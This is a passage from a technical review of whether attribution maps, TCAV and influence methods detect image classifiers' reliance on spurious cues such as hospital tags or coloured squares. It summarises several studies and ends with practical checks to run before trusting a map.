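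To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the class paired with the signal in training. They then counted how often the prediction changed to that class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and signal.

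They tested three types of explanation:

- Four kinds of attribution map, all based on the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; integrated gradients, which adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
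- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the model's loss for a given test image.

None of the maps was a class activation map, so the exact figures may not carry over to Grad-CAM.

Each map's score measures its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

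| Method | Spurious model, tag | Spurious model, blur | Normal model, tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps of the spurious models highlighted it fairly well. They did much worse with the blur. (Another table in the appendix, whose labels suggest the same comparison, has values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, and the paper does not explain the conflict.)

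The last column shows false alarms, where the maps highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For the plain gradient, the similarity was nearly as high in these models as in models that relied on the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also gave the most false alarms. This is probably because its maps depend little on what the later layers have learned, as earlier studies had found, so it may highlight a sharp-edged tag in any model.

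The ideal map is an approximation, because a model that switches to the tag's class whenever someone adds the tag may still use the hand. The hypothetical classifier $2b + 3g$ similarly followed the background in every conflict but also used the bird. A map that attributed some of the score to the hand could then be correct and still be less similar to the ideal map.

When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected both. It was less reliable for blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that a model relied on the tag. Automatic segmentation, which could suggest concepts to test, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur. For spurious models, influence functions placed more training images containing the signal near the top of their rankings,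 but a user would see this only if they chose a test image that contained the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered users who do not know the spurious signal. They compared the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the signal, reasoning that if the maps look alike, nothing will alert the user. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's scale. This difference might not help a user, who usually has no normal model for comparison. Two normal models with different starting weights might also produce different maps.

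### What people concluded from the explanations

A user study gives more direct evidence. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

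| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible signals tended to reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad maps did lower the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, even among participants who had not been told about possible signals. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so many of these participants would not have blocked the model's deployment. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models the same median rating.

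### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of spurious reliance even when people do not notice it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a simple test of whether maps find a known signal, maps of random noise scored 0.965, while ideal maps score 1, so a high similarity score can be weak evidence that a map has found the signal.

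Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. For each signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the other 30. An accuracy of 50% would mean it had found no usable information.

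Accuracy with integrated gradients maps was 99% to 100% on 3dshapes, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes. It was almost as high on images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing suspicious. On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% overall and 59% to 69% on such images.

This is consistent with the user study, because a map may contain a trace of spurious reliance that its reader cannot use, just as a model can encode a feature without using it. The method also does not detect unknown cues, because the second classifier learns from 140 models whose reliance on that particular cue the researchers already know, and someone with a single hospital model has no such collection.

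### When the cue is missing from the image

A map scores only what is in the image, so it cannot highlight a cue whose absence caused an error. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on images of sheep and cows, with a red square added to the bottom right corner of the sheep images. The test images had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

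A simple invented score shows how this happens. Suppose the network answers "sheep" when

$$\text{animal} + \text{square} - 3 > 0,$$

where a sheep contributes 1 and the red square contributes 5. A training image scores $1 + 5 - 3 = 3$, and 83% of the positive contribution comes from the square. A test image without the square scores $1 - 3 = -2$, so the answer is "cow", yet the whole positive contribution comes from the sheep. The map correctly describes what is left of the score. The missing 5 points have no location, and neither does the constant −3. A reader could easily conclude that the network had looked at the right thing and found this sheep hard to recognise.

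Bacha and George look for the cause in the training images instead. They first measure how a training image affects the loss $\ell$ on the test image, by comparing the directions in which the two images would change the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{test}}\big).$$

If $S$ is positive, a small training step on the training image also lowers the loss on the test image, and if $S$ is negative, the step raises it. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of which pixels matter most for that image's influence on the test image.

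For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps of those images highlighted the square. The maps are more informative than the choice of images, because if every training sheep had a square, as the description suggests, any influential sheep image would contain one. Without the maps, a user would still have to notice the square and suspect it.

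A test of the maps on CIFAR-10 photographs kept only part of an influential training image and took one more training step on it. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average. Keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage of the highest-scoring pixels shrank as more pixels were kept and was no longer statistically significant at 70%. This supports the maps as a guide to the effect of one further training step, which may differ from the effect an image had over all of training.

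In another experiment, Bacha and George varied the percentage of training images of dogs that had a coloured square from 0% to 100%. As the percentage rose, the network classified more ships with the square as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels fell inside the square. The network still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all training dogs had one. The test ships contained the square, so this experiment does not measure how reliably the method finds a cue that is absent from the test image, and the evidence for that comes from the sheep example.

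Tracing influence requires access to the training images, which a user of someone else's model may not have. The results also depend on how influence is measured. When Bacha and George tried influence functions, the top-ranked images were often outliers that explained little.

### When both parts occupy the same pixels

A correct map can also be uninformative when the causal and spurious cues overlap in the image, as with the shape and colour of a digit or the colour and amount of a person's hair. Separating such cues requires changing one property while keeping the other, for example by recolouring the digit.

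Outlining the labelled object does not solve this problem. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a network's maps overlapped with the outline of the person in each photograph. The outlines included clothing, which the researchers acknowledge as a source of stereotypical associations. The measure would therefore count reliance on a skirt or a tie as reliance on the person.

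They tried 22 ways of steering a network towards the person, mostly by altering the background in extra training images or by penalising the network for using it. Overlap improved in 18 of them, but accuracy fell in 16 of those 18. In the most extreme case, overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Steering may still have worked in these cases. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the background may have been as useful there as in training, and a network that stopped using it would lose accuracy. Neither number measures how much the steered networks relied on clothing.

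### Judging a map by what one expects to see

People prefer maps that highlight the object, which makes their judgements circular when they are using the map to find out whether the model uses the object. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, every training X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, so the classifier learns to use the cross. A user who expects to see the tumour highlighted may then reject a map that correctly highlights the cross.

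The sheep example shows the opposite mistake: the map looks right, but the model is wrong. The same bias can affect the design of mapping methods. When Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to Grad-CAM, they chose between versions of the method by how well each located objects. Choosing this way favours maps that highlight objects, whether or not the model relies on them.

Researchers can test an attribution method on models whose reliance they have measured independently. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with an artificial shortcut at four different rates and measured each one's accuracy on images without it. As that accuracy falls, a good method should assign less importance to the real content of the images. The paper's own method, which scores concepts instead of pixels, did so, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. None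 of three variants of a competing method did so reliably on both datasets. But a high correlation shows only that the scores move in the right direction, since a method that always gave half of the true reliance would still have a perfect correlation.

### Checks that should accompany a map

These failures suggest several checks before one draws conclusions from a map.

- Change the highlighted region and record the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues both removed the tag from horses and added it to a car, and the two tests answer different questions. If a horse and a tag are each enough for the answer "horse", removing the tag leaves the answer unchanged, but adding it to a car still reveals the reliance. Recording the score as well as the answer makes the first test more sensitive. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes a related approach for groups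 of maps, by intervening at the marked locations inside a trained network to see whether its performance changes.
- Choose the image and the class to suit the suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the cue and computing the map for the class that the cue indicates. A map of an image without the hospital tag, or for another class, may show nothing unusual.
- Compute the same map for a model that does not rely on the cue. If the tag is just as bright there, the map is responding to the tag's appearance. Ideally, this second model has the same architecture and was trained on the same images without the tag.
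- Look at many images, including the ones that the model misclassifies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most studies inspect maps one at a time without a statistical test. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and tests whether the average rankings differ across the dataset.
- If the maps of misclassified images look normal, examine the training images for a cue that the test images lack. With access to the training data, one can trace the influence of individual images, as Bacha and George did. Otherwise, one can add suspected cues to the misclassified images and see whether the model corrects its answers.
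- If two cues share the same pixels, vary each property separately. Hiding a region, or training on only the highlighted pixels as in the mask-inversion test described earlier, keeps or removes both cues together.
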